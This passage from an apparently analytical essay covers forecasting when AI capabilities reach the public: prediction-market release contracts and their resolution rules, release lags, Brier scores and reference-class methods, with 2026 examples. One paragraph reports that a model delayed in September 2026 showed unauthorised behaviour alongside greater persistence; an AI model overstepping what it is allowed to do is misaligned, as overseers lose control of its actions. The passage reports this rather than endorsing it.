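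A forecaster's choice of release lag should therefore depend on which ability the milestone tests. For a mathematics score, a lag of zero to about nine weeks after a model is announced fits the 2026 cases, although o3 and the Olympiad models took longer. For a hacking score, the lag may have no planned end. These estimates come from two American companies in a single year, and a serious attack using a public model could quickly make them too short.

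Other developers could also end the lag for a hacking milestone. Anthropic expected in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread before long, perhaps to developers less committed to safety. If another developer releases an open-weight model with those abilities, the public will have them whatever Anthropic and OpenAI decide. The US government could make Fable 5 unavailable within hours because Anthropic controlled access to it, but no order could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

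## Prediction markets on release dates

Before companies announce release dates, traders on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, buy and sell contracts on whether a company will release a given model by a given date. A "yes" share pays $1 if the company does and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys "yes" at 43 cents gains 57 cents or loses 43, and would break even over many such bets if the event had a 43% chance. People therefore read a 43-cent price as a 43% probability.

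That reading is only approximate. On 1 September 2026, one Kalshi contract had last traded at 25 cents, but buyers were offering 15 cents and sellers were asking 24. Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, written for the betting site Stokastic, put the probability between 15% and 24%. Some prices also reflect very little trading. In June 2026, Polymarket's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?* (2026) showed a 47% chance of a release by 31 July after $3 of trading.

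### What counts as a release

Polymarket's usual rule requires public access. The copy of the rule on Polymarket Explorer (2025), a site that displays the market's contracts and trades, counts an "open beta" or a waiting list that anyone can join, but not a "closed beta" or other private access. This is looser than requiring general availability, because a person can join an open waiting list and still be unable to use the model.

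Kalshi has used at least three rules for what counts as a release. For a GPT-4.5 contract in January 2024, "a beta or test version" counted, according to the exchange's letter to its regulator (Sottile (2024), in *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification*). Kalshi's terms for AI models (*MODELRELEASE*) exclude a closed beta but accept a release to only some paying members. Its general terms for product launches (*NEWRELEASE*), which can also cover AI models, exclude anything labelled "beta", "early access" or "preview". OpenAI's o1-preview, which the public got on the day it was announced in 2024, would have counted under the second rule but not under the third, because of its name.

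### GPT-6 from June to September 2026

In mid-June, traders on Manifold's *June 2026 AI model releases* (2026) gave GPT-6 a 5% chance of coming out that month. By the second week of August, Polymarket had contracts for several later deadlines. Orrery's market-tracking page *GPT-6 released by…?* recorded their prices.

| Deadline in 2026 | Price of "yes" | Implied chance of release since the previous deadline |
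|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 11¢ | 11% |
| 30 September | 43¢ | 32% |
| 31 December | 84¢ | 41% |
| Later or never | | 16% |

The last column comes from subtracting each price from the next. If the 41% is spread evenly over the last three months of the year, the traders' median date was about 16 October. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to the public on 4 September, six weeks earlier.

Much of the doubt in August was about the name. OpenAI had announced a coming model called Astra without saying whether it would be GPT-6. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) gave Astra a 78% chance of release by 30 September under any name. Dividing the two prices for that deadline gives

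P(named GPT-6, if released) ≈ 0.43 / 0.78 = 0.55

The result is rough because the prices may come from different days and because a clear successor to GPT-5 with another name also counted as GPT-6 under Polymarket's rule.

Kalshi had a similar pair of contracts, and its GPT-6 contract required the model to be called GPT-6. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, followed their prices on 2 September, two days before the public release. At 11 a.m. in New York, buyers were offering 19 cents for GPT-6 before 1 October. The price was above 80 cents by 12:30 and 87 to 89 cents by 3 p.m., and OpenAI published nothing that day. The Astra contract stayed at 93 cents or more, so traders had changed their minds about the name, not the date.

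That afternoon Hari gave six AI models the contract rules and the dated evidence, but no prices. Their median estimate of the probability that Astra would be called GPT-6 was 39%, while the market implied about 89%. The models relied mostly on five OpenAI posts that used only the name Astra. The market was right, but its accuracy depends heavily on when the price is taken. For the contract on GPT-6 before 1 October, the squared error is 0.66 at the 11 a.m. price and 0.01 at the 3 p.m. price. The AI models gave 32%, for a squared error of 0.46.

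Traders were less successful with a contract on whether Astra would be released by 3 September. According to Hari, they gave it an 85.5% chance the day before. OpenAI announced Astra on the 3rd, but initially limited access to certain organisations. Under Polymarket's rule, private access should have resolved the contract to "no", although a bet on a launch event would have been correct.

### What counted as Mythos

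Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but restricted Mythos 5, so "Mythos" counted as released to the public in June 2026 under some prediction market contracts but not others.

| Contract | Models that count | Fable 5, 9 June | Fable 5.1, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, early wording | named Mythos, or confirmed as the model in a March leak | depends on confirmation | depends on confirmation |
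| Polymarket, later wording | named Mythos, or officially "Mythos-class" | yes | yes |
| Manifold, releases in June | named Mythos, or described as Mythos-level | yes | too late |
| Kalshi, release of Mythos | "a model called Mythos" | no | no |
| Kalshi, next Mythos-class model | Mythos or Fable, except Fable 5 | excluded | yes |

All five rules required public access. Polymarket wrote its early wording, copied in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026), before Anthropic had used the name Fable. The later wording, also on Polymarket Explorer, removed most of the ambiguity by accepting Anthropic's description of a model as Mythos-class. Polymarket's contracts on a Mythos model being released by 9 June, 10 June and several later dates all went to 100%.

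On Manifold, the question's creator had to interpret the rule and decided on 8 June, a day before the release, that Fable would count because it appeared to be Mythos-class. Traders also argued over a Qwen model from China whose announcement was dated 31 May. One trader attributed the date to the time zone, and the model eventually counted as a June release.

Kalshi's contracts on a Mythos release resolved "no" for four deadlines between mid-June and 1 September. After Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the year-end contract traded between 13 and 39 cents within an hour, as buyers reacted to the headline and sellers to the access restrictions. The next day it traded at 13 to 14 cents. Hari explained the low price by assuming an 85% chance that Anthropic would release another model of this class by the end of the year, and that one launch in four would give the public a model with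 the Mythos name. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 21%.

Both readings are reasonable. A trader interested in what the public can do with AI would prefer Polymarket's later wording, because Fable performs almost as well as Mythos on most of Anthropic's tests. Kalshi's rule comes closer to suiting a trader interested in the hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards block, though its contract would also pay out if Anthropic put the Mythos name on a weaker public product.

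### "Released by" and "available on"

A model released by 30 June may no longer be available on that date, as the June suspension of Fable 5 showed. None of the release rules quoted here requires a model to stay available until the deadline, so the suspension could not undo a "yes" from 9 June. Kalshi also ends a contract early once the event happens.

After the suspension, Polymarket created new contracts on when access would return. One of them, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026), should have resolved "no", since the model returned on 1 July, a day after the deadline. The version with a deadline of 3 July rose from about 24 cents on 30 June to 99 cents on 1 July (Orrery, 2026), so even traders watching one government decision had little warning of it.

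### Many deadlines for one release

Counting how many release contracts resolve "yes" is a misleading way to measure punctuality, because exchanges keep adding deadlines for the same model, and one release resolves every contract whose deadline has not yet passed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Polymarket's contracts for 23 April, 30 April and 30 June all went to 100% together.

Kalshi had seven deadlines for GPT-6, and the release came after three of them and before the other four, a "yes" rate of 57%. The ten Polymarket deadlines on Orrery's August page ran from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Eight passed before the release, a rate of 20%. Polymarket later added a contract for 15 September, which raises its rate to 27%. The rates differ because the two exchanges set different deadlines for the same release.

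Combining several models can distort the result further. Suppose model A has eight deadlines, one at the end of each month from January to August, and comes out on 10 June. Models B and C each have one deadline, at the end of June, and both come out in May.

| Model | Contracts resolving "no" | Contracts resolving "yes" | Out by the end of June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | yes |
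| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 |

Half of the contracts resolved "yes", but all three models were out by the end of June. Eight of the ten contracts were about Model A only because it attracted the most interest.

Extra deadlines also make the market's Brier score look better than its forecasting. In the second week of August, Polymarket's prices for GPT-6 were about 0 cents for 14 August, 2 for 21 August, 11 for 31 August, 43 for 30 September and 84 for 31 December. The average squared error is 0.07, which looks excellent, but the 30 September contract, the only one with much doubt about it, has an error of 0.32. Adding more deadlines in mid-August would have improved the average without improving the forecasts.

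Counting too early causes a different error. It overstates the share of models released on time, because a model that has not come out stays open until the end of the month. In mid-June, six of the 20 models in Manifold's June question had resolved, all "yes". The prices of the other 14 implied about four more releases, which would bring the total to roughly half of the 20.

### Seventeen contracts on four releases

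The table below lists Polymarket contracts on four 2026 releases. Each contract has a recorded price from before the release, shown as a percentage, and an outcome that is clear from the rules and the release date.

| Release | Resolved "no" | Resolved "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | none | 23 April (64%), 30 April (89%), 30 June (95%) |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | none | 30 June (21%) |
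| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 31 July (47%), 31 August (63%) | 15 September (40%), 30 September (81%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 September (as GPT-6) | 21 August (2%), 31 August (11%) | 30 September (43%), 31 December (84%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 September (as Astra) | 15 August (1%), 31 August (13%) | 15 September (40%), 30 September (78%), 31 October (89%) |

The GPT-5.5 prices come from Miller's *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (2026) and another of Miller's articles. The early May price for Fable 5 comes from Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026). The "yes" outcome there depends on counting Fable as Mythos, as Polymarket did in June.

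Eleven of the 17 contracts (65%) resolved "yes", while the prices implied that between eight and nine would. The Brier score is 0.15, better than the 0.23 from always forecasting 65%. The contracts cover only four releases, so neither figure is strong evidence about the market's calibration. The sample also favours "yes" because it includes only models that were released, and contracts on models that never came out would mostly have resolved "no".

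*GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) gives a Polymarket price of 93.5%, and Manifold's traders were almost as confident. OpenAI released a preview on 26 June but did not make the model generally available until 9 July, so the outcome depended on whether the preview was open to the public. Counting the Polymarket contract as a "no" would raise the Brier score to 0.19.

A fairer sample would use one contract per release and take every price the same length of time before the deadline. Only two of the four releases have a price from about five weeks before. In the second week of August, traders gave both Astra and Anthropic's next Mythos-class model a 40% chance of release by 15 September (the second price is from Orrery, 2026). Both came out in the first four days of September.

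The choice of deadline matters even with a fixed rule. Fable 5.1 missed the 31 August deadline by less than a day, so a contract priced at 63% in June resolved "no". A sample using mid-month deadlines instead of end-of-month ones would count that release as on time.

### Suspicious bets before a launch

In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The Information reported that the bets added to suspicions that some traders had private information about OpenAI and Google, perhaps because they worked there. More companies were making sure their rules against trading on confidential information also covered prediction markets.

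The winnings do not prove that anyone had inside information. Many people expected a release that month, and some would have guessed the right week by chance. Stronger evidence would identify the accounts' owners or show that the same accounts kept winning on releases that surprised everyone else.

If employees do trade, prices become more accurate as a launch approaches, because each purchase moves the price towards what the employees know. The movement may be small, because a trader who wants to avoid attention has reason to keep bets modest, and $13,000 is little compared with the $737,000 traded on another contract for the same launch, with a deadline of 9 December.

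The jump in GPT-6's price on 2 September could have come from inside knowledge of the name, which proved correct. It could also have come from a rumour, or from traders closing bets against GPT-6, and Hari found that the number of open contracts fell during the surge. But any insiders trading that morning did not stop the price from falling to 19 cents. Late price movements can also have public causes. Miller attributed the rise in GPT-5.5's price from 64% to 93% to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

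For an outsider, a sharp rise in a market's odds of release in the last few days before a deadline is useful evidence that a launch is near, even if nobody can explain the rise. It is weaker evidence of how well traders forecast releases a month or more ahead, when there may be no settled date for an employee to leak. Traders with inside knowledge of a launch can also lose money if they have not read the rules. For example, someone who knew that OpenAI would announce Astra on 3 September could still have lost money on the contract for that day.

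## Combining capability and release lag into one probability

Capability forecasts don't cover who can use a system, so a forecaster estimating the chance that the public will have a capability by a deadline has to combine them with release-date markets, which leave out what a product can do. The forecaster also has to account for how much time is left before the deadline when the capability arrives.

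One way is to divide the time before the deadline into periods. For each period, the forecaster multiplies the chance that a system first meets the milestone then by the chance that general availability follows in the time left. The total of these products is

P(public by T) = Σ a(t) × R(T − t), for t = 1, 2, …, T

where T is the number of periods before the deadline, a(t) is the chance that technical achievement comes in period t, and R(k) is the chance of a release lag of k periods or less. A milestone can be first reached only once, so the cases do not overlap and the forecaster can add them.

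### A worked year in quarters

In this illustrative example, the capability has a 20% chance of first arriving in each of the first three quarters and a 10% chance in the fourth, which leaves a 30% chance that it does not arrive that year. Release comes in the same quarter in 40% of cases, one quarter later in 35%, two quarters later in 15%, and too late for the year in the other 10%.

| Quarter of achievement | Chance | Time left for release | Chance of release in time | Product |
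|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | three more quarters | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | two more quarters | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 20% | one more quarter | 75% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | the same quarter only | 40% | 4% |
| Total | 70% | | | 55% |

Multiplying the 70% chance of achievement by the 90% chance of release gives 63%. This is too high because it uses the same 90% whether a capability arrives in January or December, though one that arrives in December has less time to be released before the deadline.

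The same inputs give these results for earlier deadlines:

| Deadline | Achieved | Public | Public as a share of achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of quarter 1 | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| End of quarter 2 | 40% | 23% | 58% |
| End of quarter 3 | 60% | 41% | 68% |
| End of quarter 4 | 70% | 55% | 79% |

The release lag matters more for short deadlines because a larger share of the possible achievements comes just before them. Half of the chance of achievement falls in the final quarter when the deadline is the end of quarter 2, compared with a seventh when it is the end of the year. An achievement in that final quarter counts only if the system is released immediately.

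The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that no laboratory has reached the milestone when the year begins. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Suppose the 20% for quarter 1 is instead the chance that a laboratory reached the milestone in the previous quarter and has not released the system. This rules out the 40% of cases with an immediate release. Cases with a lag of one quarter make up 35 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so the chance of release in quarter 1 is 35/60, or 58%. That raises the chance of public availability by the end of quarter 1 from 8% to 12%.

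### Lags from past releases

Real lags can replace the illustrative ones, but the result depends on the date from which each lag is measured. Of the 13 models with a known interval between announcement and general availability, 11 have lags that round to zero quarters and two have lags that round to one.

Eight cases have an earlier or more informative starting date, such as the end of training, first use or a published result. GPT-6 Astra's lag rounds to zero quarters. The lags for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Olympiad gold and the first Mythos-class model each round to one. GPT-4's lag rounds to two, whether counted from the end of training or from when the model became available inside OpenAI, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) places about a month later.

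o1 has the longest lag, at three quarters. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, so the lag for o1's finished abilities may have been shorter.

| Lags used | Same quarter | One later | Two later | Later still | Public within two quarters | Public within the year |
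|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 23% | 55% |
| From announcement, 13 models | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 68% |
| From an earlier date, 8 cases | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 54% |

The announcement lags are too short, while the other eight lags may be too long as a group, since long delays attract more attention than short ones. Working in days instead of rounding to whole quarters would lower the probabilities in the last row to about 15% and 50%. Using announcement lags instead of the earlier dates roughly doubles the probability for two quarters and makes the probability for the year about 1.25 times as high.

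### What a few cases can show

Base rates from small samples need a range as well as a single figure. A common method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any cases are known. After s successes and f failures, the belief about the true rate becomes

rate ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

This is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates, with a mean of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). That mean is the success rate the record would show with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added.

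| Record | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3: State of AI Report predictions that the public would get a model or tool | 80% | 40 to 99% |
| 4 of 8: 2016 survey tasks with median dates before the 2023 check | 50% | 21 to 79% |
| 33 of 69: all State of AI Report predictions | 48% | 36 to 59% |

For the first record, the textbook formula, which approximates the uncertainty with a bell curve, gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if three successes proved that failure was impossible. For 4 of 8 it gives 15 to 85%, which is wider than the interval in the table. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated results for language models and found that the textbook intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend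 the uniform-prior method or the Wilson interval.

The forecast for a single new event is the mean, which is about 50% for either of the two larger records. The wider the interval, the more new cases should change that forecast. Two more successes would raise the estimate based on 4 successes in 8 cases to 58%, but would raise the estimate based on 33 in 69 to only 49%.

These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. If the 69 outcomes had an average correlation of just 0.05, they would carry as much information as about 16 independent outcomes, and the interval would widen to roughly 26 to 70%.

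Uncertainty about the base rate makes the combined forecast uncertain too. If a forecaster takes the chance of achievement within the year from the 4-of-8 record and keeps the timing and lags of the illustrative example, the chance of public availability is 39%, with a range of 17 to 62%. This range does not include any uncertainty about the lags.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting starts from past cases. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that people rely too heavily on singular information, which concerns the case at hand, and too little on distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Someone planning a project step by step may find each possible delay unlikely, but the chance of at least one delay may be high. They called the resulting underestimate of the time needed the planning fallacy,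 and noted that it often occurs even when people are penalised for underestimating.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's work. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, was then asked about similar teams and recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

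Flyvbjerg describes the method in three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

He dates the first practical use of the method to 2004, when the British government adopted it for large transport projects. Rail projects had cost an average of 45% more than forecast.

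Kahneman and Tversky also showed how to combine the class average with a forecaster's own judgement. For example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can correctly pick the better seller of two books 80% of the time, the weight on the publisher's own estimate is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

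The same correction works for a release date. Suppose a company's statements suggest a release in one month, similar models took four months on average, and the forecaster correctly picks the earlier of two releases 70% of the time. The weight is 0.4, and the corrected estimate is 4 + 0.4 × (1 − 4), or 2.8 months.

The curriculum story also applies to release lags. An average of only the teams that finished would have left out the 40% that gave up. Likewise, models that developers never release should be counted as missing the deadline.

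Capability and release need separate reference classes because forecasts of them have tended to err in opposite directions. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, while Musk's release dates for Grok were too early. Moving both kinds of forecast later to correct for the planning fallacy would improve the release dates but make the benchmark forecasts worse.

### When the pace changes

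The method's founders partly anticipated the objection that AI changes too fast for past cases to be a useful guide. Kahneman and Tversky cited the time a new product takes to reach the market as an example of a quantity with no clear reference class. Flyvbjerg accepted that new technologies make a reference class harder to choose and that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptional outcomes only by also predicting many that don't happen. That reply is weaker for AI benchmarks, where results have fairly often been far above the forecasts.

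A faster overall pace of model releases doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies are getting faster, because new competitors can also raise the total. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted a new frontier model from the major laboratories every 38 days in 2023 and every eight days in 2026. Five companies that each release a model every 40 days would together match the 2026 rate. OpenAI's flagship releases in 2026 were still about two months apart.

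One answer to the objection is to give recent cases more weight. If the weight of each of the eight longer lags is halved for every year before 2026, the chance of public availability within two quarters rises from 17.5% to 23%, and the chance within the year rises from 54% to 59%. But the weighting reduces the effective sample to about six equally weighted cases.

Recent cases can also be misleading. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by four American companies from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU, mostly because of regulation, but they did not delay or withhold any of the models they released publicly in the first five months of 2026. Weighting recent cases more heavily would have pushed the expected rate of delayed or withheld releases in Europe towards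 zero. Then in June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere because of US export controls, which even the latest European cases gave little reason to expect.

Lags could also lengthen again if companies face less pressure to release their models. Buck and Anders argue that this might happen to a company that pulls far enough ahead because its AI speeds up its own research.

For capabilities, extrapolating a trend often works better than counting successes. METR's longest measured 50% time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours. Reaching 100 hours takes log₂(100/27), or 1.9, more doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about seven months, until around June 2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would take 13 months, until late December 2027. The central estimate would therefore fall before an autumn 2027 deadline at the recent rate and after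 it at the older rate. A trend is also a reference class, made up of past periods instead of past projects, and the forecaster still has to decide how far back to go.

### When capability and lag are linked

The formula uses the same lags for every achievement, but the most dangerous capabilities may be both the most newsworthy and the slowest to reach the public. The illustrative lags could be an average of long lags for dangerous capabilities and much shorter lags for the rest.

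| Type of capability | Same quarter | One later | Two later | Outside the year | Public within two quarters | Public within the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0% | 32% | 65.5% |
| Dangerous | 15% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 14% | 44.5% |
| Average | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 23% | 55% |

Using the average for a hacking milestone would put its chance of public availability within two quarters at 23% instead of the correct 14%.

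A link between fast progress and long release lags has a smaller effect. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, the chance of achievement within the year is 90%, and the lags are those for dangerous capabilities. If progress is slow, the chance is 50%, and the lags are those for ordinary capabilities. The overall chance of achievement is still 70%, but the chance of public availability falls from 55% to 52%.

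Astra shows how a dangerous ability can delay public access to a harmless one. SiliconANGLE reported that the model had solved several of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems before its delayed release. The public had to wait for this mathematical ability until safeguards against hacking were in place. A forecaster should therefore consider what else a model that can reach the milestone is likely to be able to do.

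The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, gives more direct evidence of a link between capability and delay. OpenAI held it back in late September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps with long tasks, so an improvement that could help a model reach a milestone also contributed to the delay. The public did not have to wait for GPT-6.1 Astra, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra was very probably available by late November.

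Later models may stay internal for longer. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills's sources were anonymous and described a debate rather than a decision, so their account supports giving more probability to very long lags, but not assuming that releases will end.

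Companies could also delay or withhold public release for commercial reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20% expected public release. One participant thought companies would sell only cheaper models trained on the output of their best model, partly to stop competitors from copying the best one.

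In an extreme case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell when the release lag began. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop such attacks, so even if the public gets the same models, it may not get this ability.

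Capabilities can also reach the public through open-weight models, but this route is slower for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with about four months on its general index. If open-weight release were the only route and always took two quarters, the illustrative capability forecast would give no chance of public availability within two quarters and a 40% chance within the year.
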